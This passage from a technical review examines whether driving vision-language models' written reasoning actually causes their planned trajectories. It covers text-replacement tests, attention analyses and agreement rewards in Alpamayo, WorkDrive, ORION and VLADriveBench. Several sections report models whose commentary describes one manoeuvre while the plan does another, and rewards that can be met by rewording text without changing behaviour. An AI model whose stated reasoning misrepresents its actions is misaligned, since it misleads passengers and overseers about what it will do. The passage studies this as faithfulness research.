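metres to the left. The driver was in fact 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 to the left, so a rule that anyone could apply with a pocket calculator is off by 1.4 metres. A trained model can do better still. The prompt gives a speed limit of 3.24 metres per second, for instance, and the driver slowed to just below it. This is a calculation from the published sample rather than a result in the paper, but Song and colleagues also say that the priors often correlate strongly with the driver's path. A car waiting for a pedestrian is a similar case, since its low speed already reveals most of what it will do next.

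Researchers knew about this shortcut before driving models wrote any reasoning. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a simple network on the car's past trajectory, velocity and similar signals, with no camera input. It planned about as well as systems that perceived the road, and reduced the average error by about 20%. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, attributed this partly to how simple the nuScenes drives are. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that about three quarters of those drives are simple straight driving, and that the error of VAD, an established planner that produces no commentary, rose by more than 800% when its speed input was set to zero. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Drive-R1*, also found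 heavy reliance on the history input among models that do use language.

The model can do without the reasoning text as well as the images, because the ego state and recent path make both nearly redundant. Similarly, the image alone made the after-the-fact instructions that Renz and colleagues criticised nearly redundant.

#### What the drop without priors can show

Song and colleagues treat the fall to 54.56 as the other half of their case, because it suggests that the model plans from the priors and little else. However, some of the fall would happen to any planner. Most of it comes from removing the ego state, which lowers the score from 82.82 to 57.70. The images all show a single moment, so they don't reveal how fast the car is moving. Two cars travelling at 10 and 14 metres per second could have the same view, yet they would be 12 metres apart after three seconds. A careful human driver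 given only those images would do badly too. This objection is an inference from the inputs that Song and colleagues didn't test, but it fits their closed-loop results. In those, removing all the priors lowers the score by 13 points instead of 38, probably because a car can stay on the road and avoid collisions without matching the driver's exact speed.

The comparison also includes a version with reasoning and no priors (the car's speed and recent path), but no matching version with neither, so it cannot show whether the text helps when the priors are missing. It might well help, since DriveLM's planner, which had only an image and a sentence to work from, cut its error by nearly half when it stated a behaviour first. The top rows of the table therefore show only that reasoning adds nothing once the model has the priors.

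### Replacing the decision

Manalu and colleagues object that experiments of this kind compare separately trained models, so they don't show whether one fixed model's trajectory depends on its text. A model trained with reasoning may rely on it even if a model trained without it reaches the same plan in another way.

The test in the revised version of the paper answers this objection. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one and scored the resulting plan. A plan that followed the new decision should have departed from the human driver's path and lost points, but the open-loop score only fell from 92.56 with the original text to 92.39. Because this test changes the text itself, it is better evidence than anything in the table about whether the plan depends on the reasoning.

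The strength of this finding depends on how sensitive the score is, and the score is fairly insensitive. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 metres from the driver's. A scenario fails on displacement only if the average or final error exceeds 8 metres. Suppose the driver kept a steady 10 metres per second. If an edited decision made the model brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the car would end up 4.5 metres short of the driver's position and would still pass. A car that moved 3.5 metres into the next lane would also pass, as long as its heading was roughly right. But a car that braked hard to a standstill would finish about 20 metres short and fail.

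The score barely changed, so the model did not regularly obey drastic edits, but it may still have responded in smaller ways, such as slowing slightly or moving over. This follows from the published thresholds, though Song and colleagues don't present it as a result. Detecting smaller responses requires measuring how far each plan moved from the model's own unedited plan, as Manalu and colleagues later did with released models.

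### Mirroring the car's recent path

In another test, Song and colleagues left the images and the current ego state unchanged but flipped the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a car that had come from one side appeared to have come from the other. They ran this test on the version trained with reasoning and then GRPO, and on a version of OmniDrive trained on DriveMind. The OmniDrive version answers separate questions about the scene but writes no reasoning before it plans.

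In one example the road curves left. With the true history, the reasoning model's plan ends 18.4 metres ahead and 3.6 metres to the left. With the mirrored history, the model still writes that the car should steer more sharply to the left, but its plan ends 1.4 metres to the right. Song and colleagues inspected the reasoning model's outputs by hand and found that in every sample the text correctly described the visible road while the trajectory followed the false history.

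A passenger reading that text would wrongly expect the car to turn left. The test also shows that when history, images and text conflict, the plan follows the history. The top rows of the table couldn't show this because they come from ordinary drives, in which all three agree.

The plan did not fully reverse, though. It ended 1.4 metres to the right, whereas a mirror image of the original would have ended 3.6 metres to the right. The reasoning text need not be the cause. OmniDrive had no reasoning text to follow, and its plan also fell well short of a full reversal in the same scene, going from 3.5 metres left to 1.1 metres right. The unchanged velocity and navigation target are enough to explain the shortfall.

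A related test adds a small false sideways component to the car's stated velocity. When this was a tenth of the car's speed, the end of the reasoning model's plan moved by 5.89 metres on average, 2.17 times as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. Doubling the error in this way is hard to defend, though partly relying on a faulty speed reading would be defensible because the planner has no other precise source. The end of GPT-4o's plan moved by 2.55 metres, or 1.35 times the expected distance, although GPT-4o had no training on DriveMind. Its reasoning about the scene also stayed correct while its trajectory followed the false input, so the problem isn't confined to small models or to this dataset.

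### The attention shares

Song and colleagues also examined the model's attention. Each time a language model generates a token, every layer assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and each of those tokens contributes to the calculation in proportion to its weight. The researchers added up the weights assigned while the model generated the trajectory and calculated what share went to each part of the preceding material.

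| Share of attention while planning | Shallow layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Priors | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Reasoning text | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

Most of the remainder goes to other text. By contrast, while the model writes its reasoning, the share for images rises from 2.9% in the shallow layer to 11.5% in the final one. Song and colleagues conclude that the model uses images when it writes its reasoning but priors when it plans.

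The first half of that is plausible and fits the mirrored-history test, where the text still matched the road. The second half has weaker support. The reasoning text gets more attention than the priors in two of the three layers and still gets about a fifth in the last, so someone with only this table might conclude that the reasoning matters a good deal. Attention shares can't settle the question, because a token with a large weight may have no effect on the output, as with the attention maps that Kim and colleagues used in 2018, and a token with a small weight may supply the number that determines it. Song and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The replaced decision and the mirrored history are the main evidence, and the attention analysis adds little to them.

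### The Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis

Based on these results, Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning produced by training is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

The second part of that phrase is well supported for the models they trained. Mirroring the history changed the trajectory while the text still called for a left turn, so history can affect the trajectory without going through the text. This rules out mediation in Foutter and colleagues' strict sense. "Byproduct" is a stronger claim, because it means that the text has no influence at all. The evidence makes a large influence unlikely when the priors are present, but the text could still have a small influence, or a larger one in situations where speed and history don't determine the trajectory, such as a child running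 into the road two seconds from now.

Song and colleagues go further and call the disconnect fundamental to current ways of fine-tuning these models. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which they trained the model in two stages, first to write reasoning and then to plan from the reasoning it had written. This removes a possible flaw in the main experiment, where the model learned to plan from GPT-4.1's text but had only its own at test time. The two-stage model showed the same pattern, scoring 91.64 with priors and 49.61 without them.

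Other work suggests that the disconnect depends on the design. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which covers driving and robotic manipulation, reports that changing the reasoning had a "strong causal influence" on the decision when the text was on the path that generates the action. It also reports that reasoning text helps weaker models but is neutral or harmful in stronger ones. Both findings are compatible with the idea that a model uses its text when it lacks a better source, and the DriveMind models nearly always had one. Chembu and colleagues report that, across the models they tested, accuracy on causal questions about a scene was uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting trajectories. This result compares models, so it doesn't show whether any one model's text affects its action.

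Song and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which they considered the most promising way to connect reasoning to planning. They continued training the full model with GRPO on 1,000 further samples, but its open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.25 and its closed-loop score from 92.38 to 91.74. The mirrored-history contradictions come from this model. They also applied GRPO directly to the original model, without any fine-tuning. It reached 77.84 in open loop with priors but only 27.84 without them, which is worse than the 31.50 it had scored before training. In closed loop, however, the version without priors improved from 36.99 before training to 55.44, so GRPO had taught it something besides the shortcut.

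GRPO trained the full model with a reward that was 45% for accurate positions, 45% for accurate velocities and 10% for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. None of the reward depended on whether the text matched the trajectory. Suppose the road bends right, and the model writes "steer left" but plans a correct right turn. It receives the full reward, and GRPO then makes the whole answer more likely, including the wrong sentence. If a model can plan well from speed and history, this reward does not encourage it to change how it uses its text.

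Song and colleagues tried one reward that did concern the content of the reasoning. It measured the share of important objects, such as active traffic lights and pedestrians within 20 metres, that the text mentioned. The models learned to mention over 70% of them. When the researchers again added the false sideways velocity, the reasoning model's plan moved by 5.77 metres, only slightly less than the 5.89 metres before. Better grounding therefore did not make the plan depend on the reasoning. But this reward also didn't measure whether the two agreed, so a model could list every pedestrian correctly and still ignore them in its plan.

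The failure of these rewards therefore doesn't show that a reward for agreement would fail. This conclusion is inferred from the reward formulas, but it is consistent with Song and colleagues' call for new rewards aimed at causality. NVIDIA has tried rewarding agreement directly in its Alpamayo models.

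## Rewarding agreement between text and trajectory: Alpamayo, 2025–2026

In *Alpamayo-R1*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried a reward that depended on whether the text matched the trajectory. Song and colleagues had not tried such a reward. Before it plans, the NVIDIA model writes a short "chain of causation", such as a sentence about slowing for a stop sign. The reward made the text and the trajectory agree much more often, but the team measured this on a small research model, and the first weights that NVIDIA released were trained without this reward.

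### From the chain of causation to a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 takes in video from two forward-facing cameras and the car's recent motion. Its backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, writes the chain of causation. In the team's timing test, the chain was 40 tokens long and took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed to produce a plan.

A smaller network, the action expert, then computes the trajectory. It can draw on everything the backbone has stored about the images, the motion and the text. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan in small steps, much as a diffusion model refines noise into a picture:

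$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, z).$$

Here $a_t$ is the partly refined plan, $o$ the observation, $z$ the text and $v$ the correction the expert has learned to predict. With $\delta = 0.1$, the refinement takes ten steps. The finished plan consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one for each tenth of a second, which simple equations of motion convert into waypoints. Since $v$ takes both $o$ and $z$ as inputs, the text can influence the plan but does not have to.

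### Labels with one decision and its recent causes

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 700,000 video segments labelled with chains of causation. Each label belongs to a keyframe, usually a moment just before the car changes what it is doing. If the car slows behind another vehicle, for example, the keyframe is half a second before the slowing starts.

A human labeller first watches the two seconds before the keyframe and lists whatever might influence the driving, such as a stopped vehicle or a narrowing lane. She then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's first speed decision and first steering decision. She has seven options for speed, such as yielding or following the vehicle in front, and eight for steering, such as changing lane or nudging out around an obstacle. She can also pick none. Finally, she writes a text that connects the decisions to causes on her list.

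People are meant to supply or verify only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 write the rest from the video, the car's trajectory and its meta-actions, and are instructed to look for causes only in the first two seconds.

These rules fix several faults of free-form captions. A caption such as "The car should be cautious" can't be compared with a trajectory because it names no manoeuvre, so every decision now comes from a fixed list. Labellers must leave out background such as sunny weather, and unlike the BDD-X workers, they can't cite something that came into view only later. They should also prefer the nearest cause. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, the label should cite the stopped car ahead instead of the light. If nothing in the two seconds explains the decision, the labeller can mark its cause as unobserved, while the BDD-X form always required a reason.

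Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 2,000 samples with true-or-false questions. It scored the causal links in the structured labels 132.8% higher than those in free-form labels. GPT-5 also writes labels, so it is reassuring that its grades matched human grades 92% of the time.

The labels are still inferred reasons for human driving, though. Suppose a driver slows to read a house number while a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The labeller puts the pedestrian on the first list, then sees the car slow, and will probably connect the two. She chose the cause after seeing the action, so the label is a rationalisation, though one made under stricter rules of evidence. The two-second limit can also exclude the real cause, such as a roadworks sign the driver passed five seconds earlier.

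### The three-part reward

The model first learns by imitating the labels and the recorded trajectories. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't enforce agreement between text and trajectory. They then apply GRPO, the method Song and colleagues had used, with a three-part reward.

The first part of the reward scores the quality of the reasoning. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, receives the latest camera images, the label and Alpamayo-R1's text. It grades the text from 0 to 5, where 5 means both the behaviour and the reasons fit the label. The judge does not receive the trajectory, so its grade measures how close the text is to a reference, as Lingo-Judge's did.

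The second part is 1 if the text and the trajectory agree and 0 if they don't. The third penalises the trajectory for collisions, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and distance from the human driver's path.

### How the agreement check works

To compare a trajectory with a text, the check first converts the trajectory into meta-actions, using rules that label each tenth of a second once for speed and once for steering. The speed labels are gentle or strong acceleration or deceleration, "maintain speed", "stop" and "reverse". The steering labels are "go straight" and left and right versions of "steer", "sharp steer" and "reverse". Other rules search the text for the manoeuvre it describes. The reward is 1 only if the text matches the meta-actions in both speed and steering. It is 0 if the rules find no recognised decision in the text.

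Suppose the model writes "nudge left to pass the parked car, maintaining speed". It plans a steady 8 metres per second, with a curvature of 0.01 per metre to the left for one second, the same to the right for the next second, and none after that. In the first second the car's heading turns left by $8 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.08$ radians, or about 4.6 degrees. In the next second it turns back, by which time the car has moved about 0.64 metres to the left. The rules would name this "maintain speed" throughout, with ten steps of "steer left", ten of "steer right" and 44 of "go straight". Steering one way and then briefly back is how a car normally moves sideways, so both directions of control fit the text and the reward is 1. (Wang and colleagues don't publish their thresholds, so this example assumes that 0.01 is enough to count as steering.)

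If the two curvatures are swapped, the speed still matches the text, but the plan steers right first and takes the car 0.64 metres towards the parked car. The reward is 0 because the direction given in the text was left.

The user dedarrow reported this failure in *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, from simulated drives with the first released weights. The plan in the text was to nudge left past a parked car, but the trajectory curved right and caused collisions. This is one user's report and gives no failure rate, but dedarrow reproduced the failure on two computers. Wang and colleagues show milder cases from their model before reinforcement learning. In one, the text describes the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but in the planned trajectory the car stops halfway and never sets off again.

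The check covers the manoeuvre but not the reason given for it. Even on a dry road, "Nudge left to avoid the puddle" would earn the same agreement reward as the sentence about the parked car, and only the judge would score it lower.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

The team applied the rewards to a version of Alpamayo-R1 with half a billion parameters, adding them one at a time. They sampled six answers per scene and scored the most likely one.

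| Training | Planning error, ADE (m) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The 37% improvement in agreement that NVIDIA quotes is the relative increase from 0.62 to 0.85. When the model was trained with all the rewards, its text and trajectory still failed the check in about one scene in six.

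These figures probably make the model look somewhat better than it is. Wang and colleagues ran the test on "the full CoC dataset", which also supplied the training examples, whereas they describe the test data for their other experiments as held out. The agreement score also appears to use the same rules as the reward. Unrecognised text counts as a failure, so part of the rise could come from the model learning phrases that the rules recognise rather than contradicting itself less often.

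In the second row, the reasoning reward brought the text much closer to the labels, which name what the driver actually did. If the trajectory had followed the text, it should also have moved closer to the driver's path. Instead, the planning error rose slightly and agreement between text and trajectory fell, so the trajectory in this model probably depended only weakly on the text.

The team's main driving results compare models trained with and without chains of causation, before reinforcement learning. Error is measured on the best of six plans. On difficult scenes, the error over about six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, a gain of 13%. Over the first three seconds it fell from 0.315 to 0.290 metres, or 8%. On more ordinary scenes the gains were 5% and 3%. Song and colleagues had found no benefit from reasoning over three seconds. The gains are larger for longer plans and harder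 scenes, as one would expect if text helps mainly where speed and recent path are not enough to predict where the car will go. But the models were trained separately, so Manalu and colleagues' objection applies. Learning to write the text may have improved how well the backbone represents the scene, even if the expert makes little use of the words.

In closed-loop simulation on 75 difficult scenes, the car left the road in 17% of runs without chains of causation and 11% with them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a change well within the margin of error.

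### Changing the text, the action or both

Suppose a model writes "steer left" but plans a right turn. It can earn the same agreement reward by writing "steer right", by planning a left turn, or by changing both to a stop.

GRPO doesn't favor correcting the text over correcting the plan either. Suppose the model produces four answers to one scene. In the first two, the text is "go left" but the planned path goes right. In the third, both go right, and in the fourth, both go left. Their agreement rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Alpamayo-R1's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the last two answers each get an advantage of 0.5. Training encourages both equally, although the third corrects the mismatch by changing the text and the fourth by changing the plan.

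A model can therefore improve its agreement in two ways. It can learn to write text that fits the trajectory it would have planned from the images anyway. Its commentary then predicts its driving well, which is useful to a passenger, but editing the text still wouldn't change the trajectory. Or it can learn to plan a trajectory that follows the text. Only the second way makes the trajectory depend on the text, and an agreement score can't show which of the two the model learned.

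The other rewards favour some of these corrections over others. If the driver steered left, the label records that, and the judge gives a low grade to an answer that says right. The best way to earn both the judge's reward and the agreement reward is then to write "left" and plan a left turn. This may be why the planning error (ADE) fell from 2.19 to 1.92 metres when the team added the agreement reward, while the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5. ADE depends only on the trajectory, so the model must have changed its plans, not just its text. But it may have learned to plan the left turn from the images, in which case editing the sentence wouldn't change the plan.

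During training, the backbone also learns to output the trajectory as 128 tokens after the text, which Wang and colleagues say makes reinforcement learning easier. But the car follows trajectories from a separate network, the action expert. Any agreement the backbone learns between the text and its own trajectory tokens benefits passengers only if it carries over to the expert's plans.

### WorkDrive: agreement as the only reward

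*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) drops both the judge and the trajectory reward. Its model plans paths through roadworks, where cones and barriers override lane markings. The model writes its reasoning, then one of five steering meta-actions, then 15 waypoints as pixel coordinates in the camera image. Training rewards agreement between the meta-action and the waypoints, provided the answer has the right format.

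The rule averages the sine of the angle between each segment of the path and the next. An average below 0.03 in either direction counts as "go straight", from 0.03 to 0.08 as "steer", and anything higher as "sharp steer". If the path turns 3 degrees to the right at every waypoint, the average is $\sin 3^\circ \approx 0.052$, which counts as "steer right". For that path, the model's reward is 1 if it output "steer right", 0.5 if it output "sharp steer right", which has the right direction but the wrong strength, and 0 for anything else.

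A path that swerves right around a roadworks cone and then turns back by the same amount averages about zero, so the rule labels it "go straight". A model that accurately declared "steer right" would get no reward. The rule also ignores the reasoning text, so a model that declares "steer right" and plans a path to the right gets the full reward even if it reasoned that it should merge left.

Reinforcement learning raised agreement between the declared action and the path from 80.2% to 100% on 2,032 validation samples. Before it, in most mismatches the declared action was steering but the path went straight. The paths also changed, although declaring "go straight" would have been enough to fix these mismatches. Average error fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the collision rate fell from 11.49% to 7.03%. In a version trained on labels from an open model, Qwen3-VL, the collision rate fell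 less, from 8.39% to 7.43%.

A model could reach 100% agreement by always declaring "go straight" and driving straight. This probably didn't happen here. The thresholds put only the middle half of the training paths in that category, so such a model should have planned worse, not better.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that rewarding agreement alone is enough to improve planning. The reward contains no information about where the car ought to go, but it could still help if the declared manoeuvre is right more often than the path, because changing the path to match would then correct more errors than it caused. If the path is right more often, the same reward could make driving worse. Jiang and colleagues report no comparison run with a different reward, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

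GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL writes their labels, following NVIDIA's method. To prevent hindsight, the labelling model gets no future frames when it looks for causes. But it does get the decision and a list of objects that marks which ones lay along the path the car later took, so it still has information about the outcome.

### Which Alpamayo models had this training

The results in the table above are for the half-billion-parameter research model. On 3 December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) released the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model, first called Alpamayo-R1 and renamed Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. NVIDIA confirms on the *Alpamayo 1* GitHub page that this model has not had reinforcement learning. Researchers are therefore right to treat it as trained by imitation only, and dedarrow's example is not evidence about whether the agreement reward works.

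Alpamayo 1.5 followed on 19 March 2026. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), describes it as post-trained with reinforcement learning. The card lists a 45% gain in reasoning quality and a 37% gain in agreement, but these are the research model's figures. A note beside them reads "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." The card includes new results for question answering and driving, but no new agreement score.

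The card doesn't state which rewards NVIDIA used for Alpamayo 1.5 either. In *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, NVIDIA lists "alignment" among the model's strengths and credits reinforcement learning with specific improvements. This suggests that the training rewarded agreement between text and trajectory, but reinforcement learning can reward other things instead. NVIDIA's guide to closed-loop training, for example, names progress and lane keeping as common reward terms.

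NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and was also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's August overview, *LLM Info* (2026), lists the two older models as Alpamayo 1 Nano and 1.5 Nano.

Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone than Alpamayo 1 and can take navigation instructions, which the older model can't. If 1.5 does better in an outside test, reinforcement learning may not be the reason.

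## When text and action agree without influence: the June 2026 VLADriveBench tests

NVIDIA published no agreement score for the Alpamayo models it released, but Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs measured agreement in June 2026 with VLADriveBench. The benchmark measures how often a model's text and action agree, then replaces the text and checks whether the action changes to match. ORION had the highest agreement, but its driving did not follow the meaning of its text. Alpamayo 1.5's text and action agreed less often, but the model slowed down or sped up to match the text.

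The third model was Alpamayo R1, now called Alpamayo 1. All the tests ran in the CARLA simulator. Each scene had clear weather, no background traffic and one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign.

### How ORION's text reaches its planner

ORION comes from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi EV. As Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ORION*, its language model receives compressed features from the camera images and answers questions about the scene, the objects that matter and what the car should do. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next question. In a final round the language model processes the images and all the answers together and condenses them into a single planning token, a list of 4,096 numbers. A separate planner turns this token into a trajectory. With $o$ for the observation,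 $z$ for the answers, $s$ for the planning token and $a$ for the trajectory,

$$s = f(o, z), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid s).$$

Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, call the planning token the sole interface between language reasoning and action. But the images pass through the same token, so the output of $f$ need not depend on $z$.

ORION can also drive without writing anything. According to *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026), closed-loop tests of such models usually skip the answers to save time and give the language model a fixed prompt. Gu and colleagues replaced ORION's language model with a small network that handles no text, trained partly to reproduce ORION's planning tokens. It scored 80.6 on Bench2Drive, against ORION's 77.7. A model evidently doesn't need text while driving to drive as well as ORION, though text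 could still influence ORION's plan when ORION writes it. Nguyen and colleagues ran ORION with its answers switched on.

### Agreement as overlapping sets

"Maintain speed" is ambiguous. At 8 metres per second it means holding that speed, but for a car that has just set off it probably means continuing to speed up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore map each text to a set of plausible actions. Three general-purpose language models first label the text by majority vote, and their labels closely matched a human's on 200 samples. The set of actions then depends on the label and the car's current speed.

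| The text calls for | Up to 1 m/s | Between 1 and 5 m/s | 5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping speed | accelerate | accelerate | maintain, accelerate |
| Speeding up | accelerate | accelerate | maintain, accelerate |
| Slowing or stopping | maintain, decelerate | decelerate | decelerate |

Text about keeping a distance counts as slowing if the car would reach the vehicle ahead within two seconds, and otherwise as keeping speed.

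For the action, the measure compares the car's speed $v$ with the speed $v_{\text{des}}$ that the controller commands next, on the basis of the planned trajectory:

$$\delta = \frac{v_{\text{des}} - v}{v}.$$

A rise in speed of more than 10% counts as "accelerate" only, and a fall of more than 10% as "decelerate" only. A smaller rise counts as both "maintain" and "accelerate", and a smaller fall as both "maintain" and "decelerate". At 1 metre per second or less, the measure uses the difference in speed instead of the percentage change, with a threshold of 0.1 metres per second. A command to stop always counts as "decelerate". Text and action agree if they share at least one label.

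Suppose a car is moving at 2 metres per second and the text is "slow down for the pedestrian". The text's set contains only "decelerate". If the controller commands 1.95 metres per second, $\delta$ is −0.025, the action's set is "maintain, decelerate", and the two agree. If it commands 2.05, the action's set is "maintain, accelerate", and they disagree, although no passenger could feel the difference between the two commands. At 0.8 metres per second, the text's set also includes "maintain", so a command of 0.85 agrees with the text even though the action's set is still "maintain, accelerate".

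The last step is the averaging. A car that waits at a red light for 10 seconds produces 100 measurements in one spot, so a plain average would mostly describe the waiting. Nguyen and colleagues divide the route into $B$ stretches of one metre, compute the share of agreeing measurements in each, and average the shares:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{agreeing measurements in stretch } b}{\text{all measurements in stretch } b}.$$

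If the text disagreed throughout those 10 seconds, then agreed while the car covered 16 metres in two seconds, a plain average would put agreement at 20 out of 120, or 17%, while an average weighted by distance would put it at 16 out of 17, or 94%. Both are defensible, but a passenger who heard wrong commentary for 10 of the 12 seconds might prefer the plain average.

The rules are lenient at cruising speed. At 8 metres per second, "maintain speed" disagrees with the action only if the commanded speed is below 7.2, so high agreement is easy to achieve far from any hazard.

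### The scores, and text that lags behind the car

ORION's agreement ranged from 74% to 100% across scenes and distances. The Alpamayo models varied far more, as this selection shows.

| Scene and distance | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car blocking the lane, 10–20 m | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Pedestrian crossing, under 10 m | 92% | 40% | 47% |
| Green light, under 10 m | 88% | 62% | 50% |
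| Pedestrian in the lane, under 10 m | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Red light, under 10 m | 77% | 87% | 96% |
| Stop sign, 10–20 m | 74% | 92% | 100% |

In the last three rows, text and action agreed more often for Alpamayo 1.5 than for ORION. The most striking figure, 13%, comes from a single scene that Nguyen and colleagues ran three times, so it covers only about 30 one-metre stretches.

They attribute the low scores at close range to timing. The Alpamayo models brake early and are moving slowly well before they reach the obstacle, while the text continues to call for slowing. A car that has slowed from 8 to 2 metres per second and now holds that speed counts as disagreeing with "stop for the car ahead" about half the time, depending on whether the next command is slightly above or below 2. A passenger would probably find the text reasonable. This explanation can't apply at 1 metre per second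 or less, where the rule already accepts holding speed as a form of slowing. It fits best at slightly higher speeds. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, Alpamayo 1.5's commanded speed was within 10% of its current speed in all but one of 2,125 cases, whatever the text called for.

The controllers may also explain some of the gap. Alpamayo's controller computes the car's velocity for the next simulation step, a tenth of a second later. If the commanded speed refers to that single step, a car at 3 metres per second would have to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared to count as clearly decelerating, which is harder than ordinary braking. ORION uses a different controller, whose commands often differed from the current speed by more than 10%. Nguyen and colleagues don't raise this possibility, but it is a reason not to read the table as a comparison of the models alone.

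### Putting a model's own text back

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text differently in each model. In ORION, they swapped out the three answers before the final planning round. In Alpamayo, they ran the new text through the language model word by word, so the planner received the same kind of stored representation as if the model had written the text itself.

Replacing a model's text can change the trajectory by accident, for example if the new text is in a slightly different format. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues took the text the model had just written, converted it to ordinary words, and inserted it by the same procedure. They also fixed the random numbers, so any change in the plan would have to come from the procedure. The Alpamayo plans didn't change, and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres over three seconds.

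The control is less exact when the model drives the car in closed loop. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo 1.5 with its own text reinserted was 0.6 metres behind the ordinary run, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 metres behind to level. Closed-loop effects of a metre or less are therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

### ORION: the words matter but their meaning does not

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on an empty city street with a green light. They first wrote texts that should make it brake, such as one describing a pedestrian standing in the lane and instructing it to slow down and stop, but ORION planned to go faster. They then searched for a text that did slow it down and found one ORION had written while braking. On one run, inserting this text at every step shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The text mentions a stationary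 car 30 metres ahead that may affect braking distance, but it describes the road as otherwise clear and recommends keeping speed.

Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the plan by 0.429 metres, practically the same amount as the unshuffled text did. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's descriptions of this street, nearly doubled the effect, to 0.846 metres.

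The table gives averages over nine runs for the planned distance and three runs for the driving speed.

| Inserted text | What it calls for | Change in planned distance over 3 s | Mean speed when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION's own (control) | – | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| From the moment ORION braked | keep speed | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same words, shuffled | nothing | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
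| Pedestrian in the lane | stop | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light | stop | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Clear road | accelerate | +0.17 m | 6.35 m/s |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | nothing | +0.23 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts", 100 times per answer | nothing | −1.22 m | 4.17 m/s |
| "depicts", 150 times per answer | nothing | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |

Tang and colleagues' rule that replacement text should be plausible would exclude the nonsense rows. The rows with a pedestrian and a red light are better evidence because their text is fluent and in ORION's own format.

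Even these tests don't separate a text's length from its meaning. In the table, short texts seem to speed ORION up and long ones to slow it down. The pedestrian text is only about half as long as the text from the moment ORION braked, so its shortness might have hidden an effect of its meaning. But length alone doesn't explain the results. Another inserted text, about a car far ahead, is roughly as long as the one that slowed ORION and also recommends keeping speed, yet it lengthened the plan by 0.22 metres. A cleaner experiment would have compared "stop" and "keep going" in texts of equal length.

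The effects of the original and shuffled texts also matched less closely on a second, suburban road, where the original shortened the plan by 0.31 metres and the shuffled version by 0.24 metres, so word order may matter slightly there. These results still don't support the claim that ORION plans according to what its text recommends, because text with an instruction to stop for a red light raised its average speed by more than a quarter.

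Swapping ORION's text moved the car's average speed anywhere between 3.5 and 8.2 metres per second. The text therefore influences the action a good deal, but the changes don't match its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues call the text "epiphenomenal", a by-product without influence, which is not quite right.

#### Why ORION agrees anyway

Fu and colleagues used another model, Qwen2-VL, to write the commentary that ORION learned from. They gave Qwen2-VL the car's next speed and route decisions and asked it to explain them, so it produced rationalisations that matched the expert's actions by design. ORION's planner learned to reproduce the same expert's trajectory. As with SimLingo, text and trajectory can therefore match without either influencing the other.

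ORION's text also often agreed with the car's action without giving the right reason. When a pedestrian was standing or walking in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the text agreed with the action in 82% of cases but mentioned the pedestrian in only 25%.

Fu and colleagues had presented ORION's trajectories as following its reasoning. Their evidence was a set of examples and a training comparison in which adding the question-answering task raised the driving score from 74.10 to 77.74. As with Alpamayo-R1, that gain may have come from better internal features rather than from the answers.

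### Alpamayo 1.5 follows the text

Alpamayo's texts are single sentences, and so were the replacements. The street was empty in every case, but one replacement began "Stop for the stationary car in the lane" and another mentioned a pedestrian instead. A third was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear.

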